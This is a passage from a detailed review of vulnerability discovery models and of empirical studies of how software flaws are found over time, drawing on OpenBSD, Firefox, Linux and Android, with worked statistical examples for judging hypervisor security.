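The better test of a model is to compare its forecasts with later counts. Ozment collected results for seven operating systems and web servers from researchers at Colorado State University, where Alhazmi and Malaiya worked. By his account, the researchers fitted each model to the data available at a series of dates and compared its predicted total with the number of vulnerabilities eventually known. The straight-line model's average error ranged from 4.6% for Windows 2000 to 60% for version 4 of Microsoft's web server,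 IIS. The logistic model's ranged from 17% to 53%.

The direction of the errors matters more to a buyer than their size. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a product look almost free of flaws. On average, the logistic model predicted too few vulnerabilities for six of the seven products, while the linear model predicted too many for five. The researchers also tried a restricted logistic model, which used the number of flaws per line of code in earlier releases to rule out extreme totals. It had the lowest average error for five products, but its estimates were still too low for six.

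These figures may even overstate how well the models predict. According to Nguyen, whose account contradicts Ozment's, the researchers fitted each curve to the latest data and then checked it against earlier dates, which isn't prediction.

### An independent test on browsers

Nguyen and Massacci tested the models independently on 30 major releases of four browsers (twelve of Chrome, eight of Firefox, and five each of Internet Explorer and Safari), with separate tests for fit and prediction. Because the choice of database can change the count, they counted each release's vulnerabilities in up to five ways, using different combinations of the NVD, suppliers' advisories and bug trackers.

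For each release and counting method, they took the monthly totals for the first six months, then for the first seven, and so on. The fuller version of the study, in Nguyen's dissertation, had 4,507 of these series. They tried to fit eight models to each series and obtained 31,241 curves, as the software failed to fit some of the models.

The test of fit used a stricter standard than earlier work. A p-value of at least 0.80 counted as a good fit, one below 0.05 counted as a failure, and anything between was inconclusive and earned half a point:

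score = (good fits + 0.5 × inconclusive fits) / all fits

The logistic model, for example, had 49% good fits and 28% inconclusive ones, so its overall score was 0.63. Nguyen and Massacci calculated each model's score at different browser ages and considered a model adequate if it scored at least 0.5. Anderson's model and Rescorla's quadratic model never reached 0.5. The other six were adequate in a browser's first year, but the Goel-Okumoto model dropped below 0.5 after about 15 months, and the linear model and Musa's model dropped below it by about the third year. The three S-shaped models stayed at 0.5 or above until about the fourth year.

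For the prediction test, they fitted each curve to data from a browser's early months, then compared it with later data without changing its constants. They averaged the scores over the forecast months.

| Age of the browser | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 to 12 months | Straight line best | Straight line best | Straight line best, but only borderline | No model adequate |
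| 12 to 24 months | Logistic best | Logistic best | Logistic best, adequate after about 18 months | No model adequate |

The journal version, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014), also recommends using a straight line for the first 6 to 12 months and a logistic model after that.

The linear model's success makes sense if people find flaws in a new browser at a steady rate. But the model doesn't estimate the total number of flaws, so a supplier could use it to plan patches without learning how many remained.

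The logistic model's later success is harder to interpret, because it may not come from the process that Alhazmi and Malaiya described. They assumed that people lose interest in an old version, but Nguyen observes that people searching the current version of Firefox keep finding flaws in old versions, which share much of its code. Ozment suggests that a curve may instead flatten because the NVD stops listing an old version as affected. In that case, a model that predicts the number of entries well could be predicting when the database's staff stop listing a version.

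The evaluation is the most careful of its kind, but its thousands of series make the evidence look stronger than it is. They all come from 30 releases, and a 20-month series includes all the data in the 19-month one. Many also rely on the NVD's lists of affected versions, which Nguyen and Massacci later found to be badly wrong for Chrome. Nguyen expected the errors to affect mainly browsers more than three years old, but he hadn't repeated the evaluation with corrected data.

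Changing the counting method also changed which model fit the same browsers best. With NVD entries, the folded model had 55% good fits, the most of any, and the linear model failed 45% of the time. When Nguyen instead counted the bug reports linked to those entries, the linear model had 41% good fits and the folded model failed 50% of the time. The ranking may not hold for hypervisors, which have different users and different people searching them for flaws.

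### Unmeasured effort and linked discoveries

Ozment objects to the assumptions needed to justify using the models at all, which is a more basic criticism than inaccuracy. The most serious problem for a buyer is the assumption that search effort stays constant. Reliability engineers adjust for effort by counting two testers who work for one week as two weeks of testing, but nobody can do this for vulnerabilities without a record of search effort. Ozment concludes that a model can at best describe discovery under the conditions in which the data was collected.

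In the worked example, the smaller Goel-Okumoto pool should produce 12 discoveries in the third year and the larger one 15 if nothing changes. If a new search tool instead raises b to 0.5 for both at the start of that year, the smaller pool produces 26 discoveries and the larger one 65. Neither jump, nor the difference between them, could have been predicted from the two years of nearly identical records. The two AI searches of Firefox, which found 22 flaws and then 271, suggest that changes of this size can happen.

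Most of the models also assume that one discovery has no effect on the next. Ozment found many counterexamples in OpenBSD. In September 1999, someone showed publicly that attackers could exploit format string faults, a type of programming mistake, and within a year people had reported nine of them in OpenBSD. For five years nobody reported a flaw in OpenBSD's copy of CVS, a program for tracking changes to source code. Then someone found one in May 2004, and two weeks later he and a colleague reported six more sets of flaws. A new tool can also lead to a cluster of discoveries. In 2002, an early fuzzer from the University of Oulu exposed flaws in many different programs that used the same network protocol.

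Ozment tested for such links by listing the discoveries in order and checking whether flaws of the same type clustered. He had already merged the obvious cases, counting similar flaws found together by one person as a single event. Even so, 6 of the 16 types he could test showed signs of dependence, when about one would be expected by chance. The result depends partly on his own classification, which he had designed for this data. With the NVD's broader categories, only 2 of 10 types showed dependence, and one of those was "not classified".

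Links between discoveries make a vulnerability record less informative than it looks. If one insight leads to nine reports, a model counts them as nine separate pieces of evidence about the size of the pool of vulnerabilities. In the model, a burst of related finds may then look like a rising discovery rate, and the quiet period afterwards like depletion.

A small change in what counts as one discovery can determine whether any model fits. Ozment tried seven standard reliability models on the flaws already present in the oldest OpenBSD version he studied, and none fitted. After he merged 32 related flaws into 14 events, two did, both variants of a model by Bev Littlewood and John Verrall. One predicted 68 further events in the next ten years and the other 52. Neither had fitted an earlier version of the data with slightly fewer events, but Musa's model had.

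Most of the models also assume that the code stays the same. Ozment criticises studies that treated several versions of a web server as one product, because developers were adding flaws while searchers removed them. Even a study of one version can produce wrong results if it ignores updates to its code.

### Attempts to repair the models

Alhazmi and Malaiya tried to account for effort directly by measuring use instead of calendar time. Their effort-based model adds up the time that computers spend running the product, so a month with many users counts for more than a month with few. They successfully fitted it to the vulnerability records of Windows 98 and Windows NT 4.0 and, in later work with a colleague, to those of two web servers. But Ozment notes that none of this work had tested the model's predictions, and Alhazmi and Malaiya admit that usage data can be very hard to collect. Use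 is also a poor measure of search effort now that an AI system can search a product thoroughly without any change in the number of users.

Kim and colleagues proposed a logistic model that treats flaws common to several versions separately and weights them by the proportion of code the versions share. Nguyen and Massacci report that both this model and the ordinary logistic one had p-values of at least 0.99 on versions of the Apache web server and the MySQL database. Because both models scored almost perfectly, the test couldn't show whether accounting for shared code had helped.

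Reliability engineering has other models with more suitable assumptions. Brooks and Motley's model accounts for developers introducing new faults while fixing old ones, and Schneidewind's gives more weight to recent data in case the discovery rate has changed. Bayesian models such as Littlewood and Verrall's treat a long period without failures as evidence that a program is reliable. In security, that inference is reasonable only if people were looking for vulnerabilities during that period, so using these models still requires measuring search effort.

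The models also ignore severity. Alhazmi and Malaiya acknowledge that they treat all vulnerabilities equally, as a plain count does. An operator could fit a separate curve to escape vulnerabilities. Woo and colleagues, whose work Ozment reviews, did something similar for the main types of flaw in two web servers. But splitting a record leaves less data for each curve. A hypervisor may have only a handful of escapes on record, and in the worked example even 33 flaws were too few to distinguish a total of 100 from one of 200.

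## Whether reports decline as a program ages

A few years of reports aren't enough to determine how many flaws a product has in total, but they might show whether reports are becoming rarer. If nobody adds code to a version and people keep searching it equally hard, each year should bring fewer reports than the last. Researchers have looked for this decline in long-lived programs since 2004, and their results seem to conflict.

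### Rescorla's four operating systems

Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for a decline in vulnerability reports as programs aged, using ICAT, the database that later became the NVD. ICAT didn't record when a flaw entered a program, so Rescorla used the release date of the earliest affected version instead. Finding these dates took so much work that he kept only programs with at least 20 flaws, which left 1,678 entries. Many had errors. In 96, for example, the flaw was described as affecting a certain version "and earlier", but the list of affected versions was incomplete.

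Rescorla followed four operating systems from their release and counted the flaws reported in each quarter. He also grouped flaws from all the programs by the year they were introduced and counted how many were found at each age. He fitted a straight line to each set of quarterly counts. A negative slope means reports were falling, and a small p-value is a reason to reject a constant rate.

| Flaws followed | Change in the quarterly count, per quarter | p-value |
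| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows NT 4.0, 1996 (111 flaws) | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1, 1996 (106 flaws) | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0, 2000 (39 flaws) | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0, 2000 (51 flaws) | −0.63 | 0.17 |
| All programs, introduced in 1997 | −0.11 | 0.31 |
| All programs, introduced in 1998 | −0.32 | 0.16 |
| All programs, introduced in 1999 | −1.25 | Below 0.01 |
| All programs, introduced in 2000 | −1.04 | 0.06 |

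None of the operating systems had a significant trend, and reports declined clearly only for flaws from 1999. Fitting exponential curves gave the same result, except for Windows NT, whose counts were too irregular to fit. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and questioned whether publishing flaws does any good.

However, the lack of a significant trend is not strong evidence of a constant rate. The line for Red Hat Linux falls from about eight reports a quarter to fewer than two within three years, but with only 51 flaws, chance could easily have produced even a drop that large. Seven of the eight slopes are negative, which might indicate a weak overall decline. But as with Firefox, some late reports never count against old versions, and this would push the slopes down even if the rate were constant.

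When Rescorla combined all 1,391 flaws with usable dates, the number found fell with age. The fitted curve implies people find half of the flaws in about 2.8 years (the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another). Rescorla thought even this slow decline was probably overstated, because the data covered only 1997 to 2002. A program released in 2000 couldn't yet have a five-year-old flaw, so old flaws were bound to be scarce. Severe flaws, which matter most to a buyer of isolation software, seemed to run out slightly more slowly than the rest.

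### How the Laplace test works

Rescorla also used the Laplace test, which looks for a trend without fitting a curve. If reports arrive at random but at a constant average rate, their average date should be close to the middle of the period. If they are becoming rarer, more of them come early and the average date is earlier too. For n reports over a period of length T, with an average time of m:

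Laplace factor = (m − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

The denominator is the typical distance between the average date and the middle when they differ only by chance. Researchers usually treat a factor below −1.96 as evidence of a decline. If the rate were constant, the factor would be that far from zero, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

Suppose a hypervisor has 12 reports in 48 months. The denominator is then 4 months. If the average report came in month 20, the factor is −1, which could easily be chance. If it came in month 15, the factor is −2.25, which is evidence of a decline.

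The test can give a wrong result when the list of reports is incomplete. Suppose the 12 reports came steadily, one every four months from month 2 to month 46. Their average is month 24, so the factor is zero. Now suppose the company stopped supporting this version after two years, and nobody recorded that the last six flaws affected it. The average of the remaining six is month 12, and the factor drops to −2.1. The test indicates a significant decline, although people were finding flaws as often as before.

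Rescorla's data had similar gaps. The factor for each of the four operating systems fell below −1.96 only at the end of its record, and Rescorla considered the data too incomplete to trust that result. The yearly groups had a similar problem. Rescorla used a May 2003 copy of the database, so a flaw introduced in December 2000 could be at most about two and a half years old. Only flaws from programs released earlier in 2000 could be older, so the count at those ages was bound to be low.

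### A decline in OpenBSD's original code

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, repeated the test with better data. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority. If reports weren't declining even there, they reasoned, they presumably weren't declining in less carefully maintained systems. (Ozment and Schechter credit Rescorla with finding a decline in Red Hat Linux 6.2. The paper described above covers version 7.0 and finds none, so they may have used a different edition.)

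"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" covers 7.5 years and fifteen releases of OpenBSD, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998. The researchers combined OpenBSD's own security page with four public databases, then traced each flaw through the source code to the release that introduced it. Of the 140 flaws reported in that time, 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3. At least 61% of the code in the final release was also unchanged since version 2.3, so the old code probably accounted for most of the flaws simply because it was most of the product.

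Grouping the six-month releases in pairs gives yearly counts of 16, 11, 24, 7, 14, 4 and 10 reports of the original flaws, plus one in the last half-year. After three years, an observer would have thought that reports were rising. The decline is clear only over the whole period: Ozment and Schechter counted 58 reports in the first half and 28 in the second. (These add up to 86, one short of their total.) The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. When they divided the period into eighths, the intervals were so wide that a straight line, an exponential or an S-shaped curve could have fitted.

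The Laplace test also indicated a decline in reports. The first signs appeared after four years, and the result became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth.

The decline came almost entirely from fewer reports in quick succession. The number of gaps of 25 days or less between reports fell from 39 in the first half to 13 in the second, while the number of longer gaps went from 17 to 18. Searchers may have been running out of easy flaws, or one discovery may have led to a burst of others less often.

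Even in this carefully maintained system, half of the reported original flaws took more than 2.6 years to find. The true median must be higher, because any original flaws that remain will have lasted longer.

A customer who simply counted all of OpenBSD's flaws would barely have noticed the improvement. The paper's figures for each release can be split into roughly the first four years and the last three and a half:

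| | First eight releases | Last seven releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws in the original code | 58 | 29 |
| Flaws in newer code | 22 | 31 |
| All flaws reported | 80 | 60 |
| All flaws, per year | 20 | 17 |

Reports of flaws in the original code fell from about 14 a year to 8, but flaws in newer code offset most of the decline. Faghani's equation would predict this for a product whose developers keep adding code.

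Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the amount of new code in a release and the number of flaws in it, though they had only eight releases old enough to compare. Among the newer code, the code from version 2.4 had the most flaws per line. That version added the encryption library OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys. They suspected that people had searched these additions for flaws especially closely, which would partly explain the high figure.

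### Had people found two-thirds of the flaws?

Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven reliability models to the original flaws. Only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests of both fit and short-term prediction. They used it to estimate that the expected rate of reports had fallen from 0.051 a day to 0.024, or from about 19 a year to 9, and that people had found 67.6% of all the flaws in version 2.3. Taken literally, this means the version had about 129 flaws (87 divided by 0.676), of which about 42 were still unfound.

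Musa's model can't support that conclusion because it has no finite total number of flaws. With the rates Ozment and Schechter give, its curve passes 129 flaws about 12 or 13 years after release and keeps rising.

The figure of 67.6% is a measure called the purification level. Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, describes it as a normalised estimate of how free of vulnerabilities a program is, with a level of 1 meaning that none are left. In reliability engineering, it usually means the proportion by which the failure rate has fallen, which makes sense even for a model with no finite total:

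purification level = 1 − (final rate / initial rate)

For OpenBSD, this gives 1 − 0.024/0.051, or 53%, so the published figure must come from some other formula. The same mismatch appears in Ozment's 2005 paper, an earlier analysis of OpenBSD 2.2, where the rates from Musa's model give 47% but the reported level is 58.4%. For another model in that paper, the rates give 52% and the reported level is 50.5%, which could be a rounding difference. Neither paper gives the formula. Ozment says only that it is undefined for models with an infinite number of failures, and Musa's model is normally considered one of these.

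The estimate that reports of the original flaws had roughly halved is sound because it matches the raw counts. But the estimate that people had found 67.6% of the flaws is too unreliable to use for working out how many remained.

### OpenBSD and Firefox up to 2020

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020. They collected 263 flaws, including 114 found after Ozment and Schechter's study, and compared them with 1,630 flaws in Firefox between 2011 and 2020. They dated each flaw much as Massacci and Nguyen had for Firefox, by tracing the lines its patch changed back to the release they came from. When the lines came from several releases, they tried dating the flaw to the latest and to the earliest. The two dates agreed for only 38% of OpenBSD's flaws and 44% of Firefox's.

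Shi and colleagues mainly measured the number of known flaws per million lines of code in each release. This density fell with almost every OpenBSD release for 22 years, and Firefox followed a similar pattern. They concluded that both products become more secure with time. The density of flaws in newly added code rose and fell with no clear trend, so they found no evidence that developers were writing safer code than before.

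Part of this decline comes from the method. The count for each release can include only flaws that somebody had found by 2020. People had 22 years to find flaws in the 1998 release, but only about a year for one from 2019. Suppose a product always has 200 latent flaws, because searchers find 10% of them each year and developers add 20 new ones. Its security never changes, but a study like this one would show a large improvement:

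| Time between the release and the end of the study | Latent flaws in the release | Flaws the study would count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 years | 200 | 180 |
| 10 years | 200 | 130 |
| 5 years | 200 | 82 |
| 1 year | 200 | 20 |

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the last few releases may contain undiscovered flaws. This probably applies to more than just those releases, because a tenth of OpenBSD's known flaws lasted more than 7.3 years. The decline in OpenBSD's early releases is better evidence, because people had well over a decade to search them.

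The study also found roughly ten times as many flaws per line in Firefox as in OpenBSD, although their median lifetime was shorter, at 308 days compared with 477. Firefox may have had more flaws, more people searching for them, or both. Shi and colleagues concede that Firefox is more widely used and so may attract more searchers. They also counted an OpenBSD patch that fixed several flaws as one flaw, because they couldn't separate them, but counted every Firefox bug report, even when several shared a CVE. The real difference is probably smaller than tenfold as a result.

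### Fix rates in Mozilla and Apache

*Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) starts from the standard economic assumption that each additional unit of spending on security buys less than the one before. If this holds for vulnerabilities, they should become fewer and harder to fix, and fixes should become less frequent. Neuhaus and Plattner tested this on Mozilla's products (mainly Firefox), the Apache web server and Apache Tomcat, which runs Java web applications. They counted source code changes that fixed known flaws and averaged the counts over the previous 365 days.

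Mozilla's rate fell by 93%, from about 1.4 fixes a day in 2007 to less than 0.1. This may not reflect depletion, because Mozilla's developers had been moving their work to a new code repository and the study covered only the old one, where ordinary changes had almost stopped too. The rate for the Apache web server peaked in 2005 and was roughly constant from 2007, while Tomcat's rose. Neuhaus and Plattner concluded that easily fixed flaws did not seem to be running out.

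Neuhaus and Plattner's counts are a rough measure of flaws, because one flaw can need many changes. One Mozilla advisory needed 85, partly because it covered 29 bug reports. Most Tomcat flaws needed two changes because the developers repaired two versions separately. Neuhaus and Plattner could also match only some of the flaws to a fix: 292 of 417 advisories for Mozilla, 66 of 100 CVEs for the Apache web server and 21 of 89 for Tomcat. None of Tomcat's reports from before 2008 identified the fix, which could explain part of the apparent rise in Tomcat's count.

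### Why the studies disagree

Some of the studies seem to conflict only because they counted different flaws. Ozment and Schechter followed the flaws in one old version, which can only decrease in number, while Neuhaus and Plattner included flaws that developers had just added. Between OpenBSD's first eight releases and its last seven, the annual rate of reports fell by about 40% in the original code but by only about 15% in the whole product. A study of all OpenBSD's fixes could therefore easily have missed the decline in the original code.

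Rescorla's results for Windows NT and Solaris are harder to reconcile with OpenBSD's, since those two records also covered about seven years and had more than 100 flaws each. Ozment and Schechter blame the database, which might not list all the old versions that a flaw affected. But such omissions remove late reports from an old version's record and create a false decline, so they can't explain why Rescorla found no decline.

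Other dating errors could have hidden a real decline. *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Ozment, 2007) points out that Rescorla ignored patches and service packs, which can add code to an operating system after its release. If a service pack added a flaw to Windows NT 4.0 in 1999, Rescorla's method would treat it as part of the 1996 release. Rescorla also noticed that ICAT sometimes listed flaws in other programs, such as Microsoft's Exchange mail server, under the version of Windows those programs ran on. Either error could keep the count steady even as fewer of the original flaws were left to find. Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by tracing each flaw to its source.

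A decline can also be hard to detect in a short record. FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 were only about three years old when Rescorla studied them, and OpenBSD's decline wasn't statistically significant until about year six. Ozment's 2005 paper covered only four and a half years of OpenBSD and couldn't rule out a constant rate either.

That paper also shows how merging related flaws can change the apparent trend. Ozment counted 79 individual flaws in OpenBSD 2.2, or 68 after merging flaws found together or fixed in one bundle.

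| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | January to May 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each flaw counted | 24 | 18 | 22 | 13 | 2 |
| Related flaws merged | 19 | 17 | 17 | 13 | 2 |

In Ozment's dissertation, no reliability model fit the data until he merged related flaws. Merging also made the decline less clear, because most of the related flaws were found early. In a product whose related flaws were mostly found late, merging could make the decline clearer. Ozment and Schechter warn that they may have overstated how much OpenBSD's remaining flaws had been depleted, because they counted each bundle of fixes from an outside supplier as one flaw.

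The choice of program may also be part of the explanation. OpenBSD's developers had audited their code extensively before the study began and continued to prioritize security. Its record is good evidence that reports can decline in old code under such conditions, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a hypervisor whose developers spend most of their time on new features.

### The effort nobody measured

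None of these studies measured search effort. Rescorla had no measure of it except the number of flaws found, which was the very thing that effort was supposed to explain. The effect on the conclusions could be large. Reports of OpenBSD's original flaws fell from 58 to 28, and the meaning of this depends on how hard people were searching in each half:

| Search effort in the second half | Reports per unit of effort, first half | Reports per unit of effort, second half |
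| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as much | 58 | 14 |
| The same | 58 | 28 |
| Half as much | 58 | 56 |

If the effort spent searching for flaws doubled, they became far harder to find, but if it halved, they were almost as easy to find as before and there is no sign that they are running out.

Ozment thought it likely that many more people were searching for flaws in 2002 than in 1997, because interest in computer security had grown so quickly. If so, OpenBSD was improving faster than its reports suggested. But searchers may also have moved between parts of the product. Ozment and Schechter expected new security programs such as OpenSSH to attract a disproportionate share of attention, which left less time for the original code.

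Ozment suggested estimating effort from the number of people who post on security mailing lists, which might at least indicate whether effort had doubled. By 2007 he thought the problem of estimating effort was unlikely to be solved. Neuhaus and Plattner counted the people who committed fixes, though fixing a flaw is different work from finding one. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of these people rose and fell with the number of fixes.

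Even good records of the hours spent looking for flaws wouldn't settle the question, because search methods also change. In 2026, an AI model found an old flaw in OpenBSD, which people had been auditing for decades.

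## How old code is when its flaws are found

Because search effort is hard to measure, some researchers have stopped counting reports and instead measure each flaw's lifetime, which is how long it was in the code before developers fixed it. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* that uneven searching distorts lifetimes less than it distorts counts. Lifetimes also help test the common belief that code in use for many years has few flaws left.

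### Tracing a fix back to its origin

Researchers measure a flaw's lifetime by tracing the fix back to the change that introduced the flaw, much as Massacci and Nguyen did for Firefox. Most open-source developers record every change, or commit, in a system such as Git, whose "blame" command identifies the commit that last changed each line the fix deleted or altered.

Dating a flaw by tracing the lines its fix changed can go wrong in several ways. The last change to a line may only have renamed a variable, which makes the flaw look younger than it is. If the fix only adds a missing check, there is no old line to trace, so researchers have to use the neighbouring lines. One CVE can also cover several mistakes. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite a flaw in Linux's Bluetooth drivers that came from five commits spread over eight years. They dated such flaws from the earliest commit.

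They tested three methods on 1,171 CVEs whose origins other people had traced by hand. The first, from an earlier study by Frank Li and Vern Paxson, uses the most recent commit that the blame command identifies. Li and Paxson meant it as a lower bound, and it underestimated lifetimes by 347 days on average. The second, from a tool called VCCFinder, picks the commit blamed most often. The tool's makers had estimated its accuracy at 96%, but in this test it was about 40%.

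For their own method, Alexopoulos and colleagues gave up on finding the exact commit and estimated a date instead:

estimated date = Σ(b × d) / Σb

Here d is the date of a blamed commit and b is the number of times the command points to it. If a fix leads three times to a commit from 2012 and once to a commit from 2016, the estimate is 2013. The estimated lifetimes were 117 days too long on average, with a standard deviation of 933 days. An estimate for a single flaw is therefore almost useless, but most of the error averages out over many flaws. For an average over 100 flaws, the margin of error is about 176 days.

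When Linux developers fix a flaw, they often name the commit that introduced it, on a line of the commit message that begins with "Fixes:". Even these records are approximate. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) points out that maintainers often squash several patches into one commit, which hides the step that introduced the flaw. Linux also moved to Git in April 2005 without its earlier history, so every older flaw appears to date from that month.

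### Lifetimes in eleven projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues linked 5,914 CVEs to their fixes in 11 open-source projects, written mainly in C or C++, and obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of them. The average was 1,501 days, or about 4.1 years, and the median was just under three years. The projects differed widely:

| Project | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
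| Firefox | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| QEMU, which imitates hardware for virtual machines | 4.8 years | 4.3 years |
| OpenSSL | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump, which displays network traffic | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |

A short average lifetime can mean that people find flaws quickly, or that most of the code is too young to contain old flaws, so these figures don't rank the projects by security. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that lifetimes closely followed the average age of a project's code, and they advise against comparing projects by lifetime alone.

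The lifetimes were close to an exponential distribution:

share of flaws that last longer than t days = e^(−t/1501)

Under this formula, half of the flaws last less than 1,041 days. It fits well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data. The formula would mean that an old flaw is as likely to be found tomorrow as a new one.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also looked for an effect on lifetimes from fuzzing, which is automated testing that feeds a program many varied inputs and watches for failures. Fuzzing became common in open-source projects around 2016. The researchers expected lifetimes to rise at first, as fuzzers exposed old flaws, and then to fall as fuzzers caught new ones early. In Linux, they compared memory flaws, the usual targets of fuzzing, with all other flaws. The two groups followed the same trend until 2020, and neither showed the expected fall.

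One possible reason is that fuzzers kept reaching code that earlier fuzzing had missed. A researcher reported a batch of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and a second batch in 2019, and a different team then found more with a new technique. But the study may also have missed much of the benefit of fuzzing because it included only CVEs. Syzkaller, the main fuzzer for Linux, had led to more than 3,000 fixes. Most of these never received a CVE, in some cases because developers fixed the flaw before release.

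### The quiet period after a release

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues measured time from a version's release, using 700 releases of 38 popular programs. For each release, they compared the wait for the first publicly reported flaw with the wait from then until the second. The first wait was longer in 431 releases (62%), although it should usually be shorter if people find the easiest flaws first. The median wait for a first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues called this longer first wait the honeymoon effect and attributed it mainly to attackers needing time to become familiar with a new version.

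The effect is smaller than it may seem. If reports arrived at random at a constant rate, half the time the first wait would still be the longer one, and the median ratio would be 1. About a fifth of the first flaws were already public when the new version came out. When Clark and colleagues included these, the median wait fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0. Reports also tend to come in clusters, as they did in OpenBSD, so the first may lead quickly to the second. Clark and colleagues list this as a possible cause, and it would produce a quiet period even if new code were no harder to search than old code.

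Clark and colleagues found that 77% of the first flaws also affected an earlier version, so people had missed them through at least one previous release. The true share may be lower, because the NVD sometimes lists old versions that a flaw doesn't affect, as Nguyen and Massacci found with Chrome. Clark and colleagues corrected more than 3,000 version entries by hand, which should have removed some of these errors.

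Firefox later allowed a natural comparison of fast and slow change. In 2011, Mozilla began releasing a new version every six weeks, each adding an average of 290,000 lines of code. It also maintained an extended-support version for organisations, which received little besides security fixes. In *Moving Targets*, Clark, Collis and colleagues counted 465 flaws reported in the fast-changing versions while both kinds were available. Of these, 420 (90%) also affected the extended-support version, so they were in older code that the two shared. Only five of the other 45 were introduced in a new release and became public while that release was still current. Clark and colleagues concluded that frequent change may protect users, because attackers have to keep learning new code.

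However, six weeks is short compared with the average lifetime of a Firefox flaw, which is 1,339 days. With that average and a constant chance of discovery, only about 3% of the flaws found at any time, or about 14 of the 465, would be less than six weeks old. The actual figure of five is lower, which may indicate a real quiet period, but most of the flaws found would have been in old code even without one. Most of the code also carries over to each new release, so people can still find its flaws later.

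### Android's evidence that flaws thin out

Google's data on Android, its phone operating system, seems to contradict these findings. *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) reports that about half of Android's memory bugs (mistakes such as writing past the end of a buffer) were less than a year old. In the 11 open-source projects, only about a fifth of the flaws were that young.

Google (2024) turned this observation into a forecast. If flaw lifetimes are exponentially distributed with an average of *L* years, the share of flaws left in code after *a* years is e^(−*a*/*L*). With the 4.1-year average from Alexopoulos and colleagues, five-year-old code has 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. With the 2.5-year average that Google assumed in its simulation of a growing product, it has 7.4 times fewer. Both ratios are calculated from the formula rather than from counts of flaws in old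 code, and they are correct only if people find the same fraction of the remaining flaws each year.

Google also cites Alexopoulos and colleagues as confirming that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. This overstates their result, since half of the flaws they studied had lasted about three years or more.

Android's record is better evidence that old code improves. From about 2019, its developers increasingly wrote new code in languages that prevent most memory bugs, and left most of the old code in place. Memory bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. There were 27 memory bugs by September 2024, and Google projected 36 for the full year. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

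If people had kept finding flaws in the old code at a constant rate, the total could hardly have fallen so far. But Google was also making its old code safer in other ways, and it doesn't report how hard people were searching for flaws. The drop is good evidence that memory flaws became rarer in Android's record, but weaker evidence for any particular rate at which flaws decline as code ages.

### More flaws per line, but fewer flaws in total

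Old code can account for most of the flaws found in a mature product even when new code has more flaws per line, because there is so much more old code. Suppose a hypervisor has 1.8 million lines of old code, its developers add 40,000 lines in a year, and people looking for flaws find 10% of those in the old code and 10% of those in the new.

| | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines | 1,800,000 | 40,000 |
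| Latent flaws per thousand lines | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Latent flaws | 180 | 20 |
| Flaws found in the year | 18 | 2 |

The new code has five times as many flaws per line, but 90% of the flaws found are in the old code. This resembles Firefox's record.

New code would account for a larger share of the flaws found in a faster-growing product, as it does in Android. If the hypervisor's code doubled every six years, like the code in Google's simulation, its developers would add about 220,000 lines in the year, containing 110 flaws. Searchers would find 11 of these, so new code would account for 38% of all the flaws found. It would account for most of them if developers added more than 360,000 lines.

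A record full of flaws in old code therefore doesn't show that new code is safe. In the first example, 18 of the 20 new flaws are still undiscovered at the end of the year, when the code containing them becomes old code. They replace the 18 flaws that searchers removed from the old code, so it never runs out of flaws even though each line becomes safer with age.

### The flaws missing from the averages

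The average lifetimes so far include only flaws that have been found. Flaws still hidden will have longer lifetimes, so leaving them out makes the average too short. Suppose a program has 100 flaws at release and gains no more, and each has a constant chance of discovery that gives a true average lifetime of ten years.

| Years since release | Flaws found | Average lifetime of the flaws found |
| --- | --- | --- |
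| 5 | 39 | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 63 | 4.2 years |
| 20 | 86 | 6.9 years |
| Eventually | 100 | 10 years |

After five years, the measured average is less than a quarter of the true one. The averages are the same if developers instead add flaws at a steady rate and a researcher looks only at those fixed in year 5, 10 or 20. The average then rises only because the product is getting older.

This could explain much of the rise in average lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues found, which was about 43 days a year. They considered a more hopeful explanation, that developers were adding fewer flaws while people kept finding the old ones. They thought it less likely because the distribution of lifetimes stayed exponential as the average rose.

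Undiscovered flaws also complicate a large study of kernel bugs. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, published by the firm Pebblebed, Qu (2026) collected 125,183 Linux bugs from "Fixes:" lines. Most were ordinary bugs, and only 158 had a CVE in the data. The average lifetime was 2.1 years and the median was 0.7 years. For bugs fixed in 2025 alone, the average was 2.8 years and the median was 1.0. The oldest bug, a buffer overflow, lasted 20.7 years.

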